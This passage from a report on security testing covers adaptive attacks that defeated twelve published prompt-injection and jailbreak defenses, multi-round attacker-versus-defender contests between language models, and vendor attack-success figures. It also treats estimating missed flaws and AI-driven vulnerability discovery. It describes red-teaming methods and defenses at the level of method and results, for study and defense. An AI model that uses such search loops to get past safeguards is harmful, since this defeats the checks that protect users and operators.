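This conclusion depends on Lowe's assumptions that nobody can break the encryption or alter an encrypted message, that secret keys stay secret, and that users can always tell one kind of message from another. In *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, Meadows examined the original method with a different tool, which starts from a forbidden result and works backward. It found Lowe's attack and a new one that his assumptions excluded. In the new attack, the intruder sends Bob's reply to Alice as if it were the start of a new conversation. Alice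 finds the number N_B where she expects a name, and asks the network's key server for the public key of a user called N_B. Her request is not encrypted, so the intruder can read N_B.

Formatting messages properly prevents this, so Meadows's result does not refute Lowe's theorem. But three other researchers, including Needham, had also "proved" the original method correct. Their logic assumed that participants never give away secrets, but Charlie gives away Alice's.

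### Why a language model is harder to prove safe

A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all. One that can read 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible inputs. A proof would have to exploit some regularity in the model, and Fluri and colleagues point out that even proving that a network resists small changes in its input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

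Lowe's step from a small system to a large one depended on Alice treating every random number in the same way, so that checking one number covered them all. Language models do not behave this consistently. A remark about a phone battery changed the forecasts of the most consistent model that Andrews and Sarkar tested. Good results on small problems don't carry over to larger ones either. When the researchers added questions that linked two shares, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which was more than the average profit in the basic test with one share.

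The goal is also hard to write down. Lowe could state his in one sentence, but nobody has a precise definition of a good deal or a reasonable argument. Where a precise rule exists, an ordinary program outside the model can enforce it. For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects any contract that would lose money.

### Which method would have caught the known flaws?

Training an adversary against KataGo showed that it misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. A search over starting positions might have found this flaw faster, but only with a reference player who understands rings. A weak human player would have been good enough, whereas earlier versions of KataGo would probably have made the same mistake. Checking whether KataGo evaluates a mirrored board the same way would have missed the flaw, because a mirrored ring is still a ring. Comparing KataGo's evaluation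 before and after its recommended move would have revealed the flaw just before a ring was captured, but such positions are very rare in ordinary games. Extrapolating from playing strength would have been the most misleading method, because the adversary lost to amateurs and the trend would have predicted that it could never beat KataGo.

Discovering that Needham and Schroeder's protocol left out a name required a model checker and an intruder with his own account. A trained opponent could probably have found the flaw too, since the attack takes only six messages, but it would also have needed an account.

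The buyer who follows causal decision theory would pass an ordinary test for Dutch books, because his probabilities are consistent at any one time. He contradicts himself only when a tester asks about the same purchase on different days, expecting a loss on Monday and a gain on Tuesday. A trained seller could also find the losing game if the tester let it predict the buyer by running a copy of him. A proof is the quickest way to find this flaw. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved, without an experiment, that every buyer who reasons this way will accept the offer.

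### A test plan for a negotiating agent

Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. A smaller company might use an agent to buy 50 laptops a month, usually at $800 each, and be willing to pay up to $1,000. The prices and losses in this example are invented, but the tests are the ones described above.

The company starts with a safeguard it can prove works, a short program outside the model that blocks any payment over $1,000. If no order can exceed $10,000, there are only a million possible prices in whole cents, and a computer can check the program on all of them. Such a limit is worth having, since in Zhu and colleagues' experiments one small model went over its budget in 11.8% of cases and even the stronger o4-mini did so in 3%. But the program will not stop the agent from paying $999 for an $800 laptop.

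Next, the testers look for contradictions, which requires no opponent. In separate conversations, they ask the agent how much it would pay for a certain laptop and how little it would accept for it, varying the wording and adding a few irrelevant remarks. If the agent would buy at $860 and sell at $820, a dealer could repeatedly buy the laptop from it and sell it back for a $40 profit.

They then train a seller against the agent in 80 situations, which combine five budgets, four deadlines and four numbers of competing sellers. For each situation, the search keeps the seller's instructions that lead to the highest price, and the testers compare that price with the lowest of three quotes, which is what a simple buyer would pay. The search varies the budget because Zhu and colleagues found that agents with more money bargained less. Some paid more than the list price after telling the seller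 their budget.

The testers repeat the search and give the seller one advantage at a time:

| Seller | Average price |
|---|---|
| Before the search | $805 |
| After the search | $850 |
| After the search, with the agent's instructions | $870 |
| After the search, with the company's limit | $960 |

These results would suggest a simple fix. The company can leave the limit in the outside program and not tell the agent, which then cannot reveal it.

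Finally, the testers run the search with older and newer models as the seller. They use models from several companies because ability alone may not predict the result. Suppose three successive generations raise the price by $12, $25 and $50. The testers first check whether the first two increases would have predicted the third. They would have, because the increase roughly doubled each time, so the next generation may raise the price by about $100. On 50 laptops a month, that would be a monthly loss of $5,000.

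If the company can afford to lose only $1,500 a month, it can lower the outside limit to $830. The agent then cannot overpay by more than $30 per laptop, even if every seller learns the best trick. It will also turn down honest sellers who charge more than $830, and the company can estimate from past purchases how often that would happen.

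## How much does a clean test prove, and do repairs last?

If the company with the laptop-buying agent ran every test and found nothing, it would know only that particular attackers, with a particular budget, had failed. How much that proves depends largely on whether those attackers could adapt. Developers have often tested their defenses for language models against attackers that could not adapt.

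### Twelve defenses that had passed their tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses again in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But they typically test with attack texts that worked on earlier models, or with a general search program that has little computing power.

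The title refers to the order of moves. Suppose three attacks exist and a defense can block any two. If the test uses two attacks published last year, the developer blocks those two and reports an attack success rate of zero. An attacker who picks at random gets through a third of the time. An attacker who finds out which two are blocked uses the third and always succeeds. Real attackers can move last, because the developer has to release a defense before they attack it.

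In the new tests, a program or a person wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the most successful texts to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways: with calculations on the model's internal values, with reinforcement learning, with a search in which a language model varied the best texts so far, and with a competition among over 500 people. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

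| Type of defense | Defenses | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate program that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
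| A hidden check | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Attacks using the fixed texts of a standard test had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers followed each developer's own test procedure. Training on known attacks failed here much as it had for KataGo. MELON depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works, but the search beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge.

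Nasr and colleagues had advantages that many real attackers lack. They did not limit computing power, and they gave their search the confidence scores of some of the detectors. Their results show that triggers exist and that a determined researcher can find them, but not how much the search would cost a criminal. They reply that a defense offers no real security if someone can defeat it in a day on ordinary hardware. That is right for a valuable target, though they also recommend detectors as a cheap way to stop casual attackers.

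On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. The contestants had an advantage, because there were many of them and only one had to succeed. Still, a company that relies on automated search alone will miss some flaws that people find.

### From the first attempt to the fifteenth

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much being able to adapt helps an attacker when everything else stays the same. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as keeping a password secret or judging a scientific paper, and had three models play both attacker and defender in 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept a memory of earlier ones, while the defender had no memory of previous rounds.

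| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | By round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. These are the revised figures. Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the longer contests.

Extra attempts alone do not explain the increase. In a separate comparison on three scenarios, an attacker that remembered its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one without that memory won none of 36 with the same number of attempts. The researchers also replayed recorded attacks, and 67% worked again on the same model but only 12% on a different one. A list of attacks collected on one model can therefore make another model look much safer than it is.

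An attacker who can choose the scenario will succeed far more often than the overall rates suggest, because a model that does well in one scenario may do badly in another. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model and scenario, Opus 4.6 gave away a secret in 38 contests, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. In a different scenario, Gemini accepted forged review scores in 47 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus 4.6 in none.

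Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that revised their requests. But most of these succeeded within the first one or two revisions, and further rounds added little. The number of rounds a test needs evidently depends on the attack and the target.

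### What AI companies now report

AI companies have begun to publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat summarized Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With the safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%.

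Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model Fable 5.1 adds an outside test that the company Gray Swan developed with British and American government institutes. Its 37 scenarios come from attacks used in public competitions. Anthropic also describes two layers of protection, one that inspects incoming text and one that can block the agent's actions, and argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. But an adaptive attacker can search for text that passes both, and Nasr and colleagues defeated several combined protections this way.

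OpenAI concluded that the common tests had become too easy for its latest models, so it trained a model called GPT-Red to attack them and used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results from August. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages. A newly trained attacker might succeed with more of its direct attacks, because GPT-Red had helped to train the model it was testing.

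OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over attempts, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 57.1% after 200 attempts. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much success varied between the attackers' goals.

### Estimating what a search has missed

A company can't tell from any of these figures how many flaws its testers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching more and seeing how many are already marked. Software testers can make a similar estimate by having two teams search independently and seeing how many flaws both find.

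Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 50, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 40, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, its 50 imply a total of 200:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 50) / 10 = 200.

The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 120 remain. This estimate is rough because, with 200 flaws in total, the overlap would usually fall between 5 and 15 by chance, giving estimated totals from 400 down to 133.

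A more serious error arises because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 1,040 flaws, of which 40 are easy to find and 1,000 are hard. Each team has a 50% chance of finding any given easy flaw. The first team finds 2% of the hard ones and the second finds 3%. On average, the first team finds 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, the second finds 20 and 30, and both teams find about 10 of the same easy flaws and 0.6 of the same hard ones. These counts are almost the same as before, so the formula again gives about 190, but the true number is over five times as high.

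In general, let a be the first team's chance of finding a given flaw and b the second team's. The formula gives roughly

N / (1 + cov(a, b) / (ā b̄)),

where ā and b̄ are the average chances and cov(a, b) measures how far the two rise and fall together. If both teams find the same flaws easy, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If they divide the work, as Carlini and colleagues' copies of Mythos Preview did by starting on different files, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Flaws that neither team could ever find leave no trace in the data.

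The testers also have to decide what counts as the same flaw. In Jain and colleagues' contests, the three attackers together succeeded 25, 30 and 53 times against the three defenders, and no successful text occurred twice. If each text counted as a separate flaw, the formula would give an infinite number. That is a fair description of the possible wordings, but it doesn't help with planning repairs. Counting weak scenarios would be more useful, and 15 of the 21 scenarios had at least one successful attack.

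### How often do others find the same flaw?

The overlap between teams also determines how much repairs help. Suppose the first team in the example works for the developer, who repairs the 40 flaws it finds, and the second works for a criminal. The developer has removed under 4% of the 1,040 flaws but 21% of those the criminal would have found. The correlation that makes the estimate too low also makes repairs more effective against an attacker with similar methods. Repairs give little protection against a more capable attacker, who finds mostly flaws that the developer's team could not.

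In the private collection of zero-days from 2017, outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year. Some newer evidence comes from Anthropic's project to find flaws in open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, at a time when Anthropic's public record listed 202 repaired flaws. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, also noted that the firm AISLE had found and repaired a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report.

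These cases don't yield a yearly rate of rediscovery, because the flaws had been in place for different lengths of time and a maintainer may remove a flaw by accident. The double discovery in EDK II suggests that the rate has risen since 2017. If it has, finding and repairing secret flaws does more good now than it did then.

### Repairing one flaw or a whole class

A repair can also remove flaws that nobody has found. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, a program normally cannot read or write outside the memory set aside for it. About two thirds of the flaws that Anthropic (2026) lists under public catalog numbers are memory errors. If two thirds of the 200 flaws in the first example were also memory errors, rewriting the program in such a language could remove about 130 of them, compared with the 80 that two teams found one by one. The real share may be lower, since Anthropic's researchers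 deliberately looked for memory errors. A rewrite also introduces new mistakes.

Repairs aimed at a whole class of flaw have gaps too. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. Carlini and colleagues explain that such programs cannot avoid unsafe operations because they have to deal directly with the hardware. The error was in one of these operations, although the model could not turn it into a working exploit. A safer language would not have fixed Needham and Schroeder's protocol either, because its flaw was a name missing from the messages. Lowe's proof covered that whole class of attack, but only under his assumptions.

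Language models have no equivalent of a memory-safe language. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false authority, but secrets leaked just as often as before. Like the written rules that helped bargaining agents, it worked on one kind of mistake, and the researchers did not establish how long it would keep working against an attacker trained to get around it.

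A more durable repair removes the attacker's access or gain. According to Anthropic's system card, any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. If an agent can read email but cannot send anything, a malicious message may still fool it, but it cannot forward the user's files. The limit on laptop prices works the same way. In the condition p × G > C, such a repair lowers G for every trigger at once, including undiscovered ones. It also makes the agent less useful.

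### When does fixing flaws one by one run out of flaws?

The supply of flaws depends on how fast programmers add new ones. If they add a flaws a year, and people find and repair a share r of the existing ones each year, the total settles at

N = a / r.

An average lifetime of four years, as in the large open-source projects described earlier, corresponds to r = 0.25. At that rate, the number of flaws in a project that adds 500 a year would level off at about 2,000. Doubling the speed of repair would eventually halve that number, while catching nine tenths of new flaws before release would eventually reduce it to 200. If the programmers made no changes except repairs, the 2,000 would fall to about 100 in 12 years, or take longer if the last ones were unusually hard to find.

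An attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each of 200 flaws. The chance of finding at least one is 87%, and repairing 80 flaws reduces it only to 70%. The developer would have to repair 190 to bring it below 10%. Repairing flaws one by one therefore works best for a small program that rarely changes.

Large programs still have many flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repaired 271 in one version of the browser while testing the model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the previous model had found less than a tenth as many in an earlier version. The earlier model's dwindling finds therefore didn't mean that Firefox was nearly clean.

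### Who gains from better search?

Anthropic expected defenders to gain in the end and tried to give them a head start. According to its launch announcement, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Mythos Preview to firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organizations, from April 7 without releasing it to the public. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

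Carlini and colleagues base their optimism partly on fuzzers. These tools did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defense. Defenders can also search new code before anyone else sees it, which reduces *a* in the formula above. The researchers warned that the transition might be "tumultuous" and that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies released such models carelessly.

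The opposing argument relies on repairs being slow. In April, fewer than 1% of the flaws were fully repaired. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count for open-source software in May, and Anthropic updated it on November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
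| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every patch. Some flaws in the backlog are probably not real, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate includes real flaws that were already known or that the maintainers do not plan to repair, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

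The overall count of repairs rose by 208, from 421 in September to 629 in November. VulnCheck's harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since September, but that is the number in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which is incomplete. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, also concluded that part of the criticism rests on a misreading. The 1,654 duplicates VulnCheck cites do not show that outsiders found those flaws first, since Anthropic uses "duplicate" for flaws that its own models found more than once.

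Other parts of the criticism hold up better. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws high or critical, but Garrity found that the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that severe. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders repaired them in time, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic had released too few details for outsiders to judge.

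Repairs go faster when a company owns the code. In the first three weeks of a product based on another Anthropic model, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software. Open-source projects often depend on unpaid volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from September 17 to October 6 to give its volunteers a rest. It still published 34 flaws in September, more than in any earlier month.

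The head start was short. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. That month, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but still blocked many requests related to attacks.

Better search also makes incomplete repairs more dangerous. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses repairs that programmers add to a project's main code but forget to copy into the released versions that people use. Finding these omissions used to be very hard and is now easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that AI agents can build an exploit from public clues before the maintainers release a repair.

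The balance will therefore probably differ between kinds of software. A browser maker that can search its own code, repair it within days and update its users automatically should benefit from better search fairly soon. Server firmware and small volunteer projects may be worse off for years, because attackers can learn about a flaw long before most users receive the repair.
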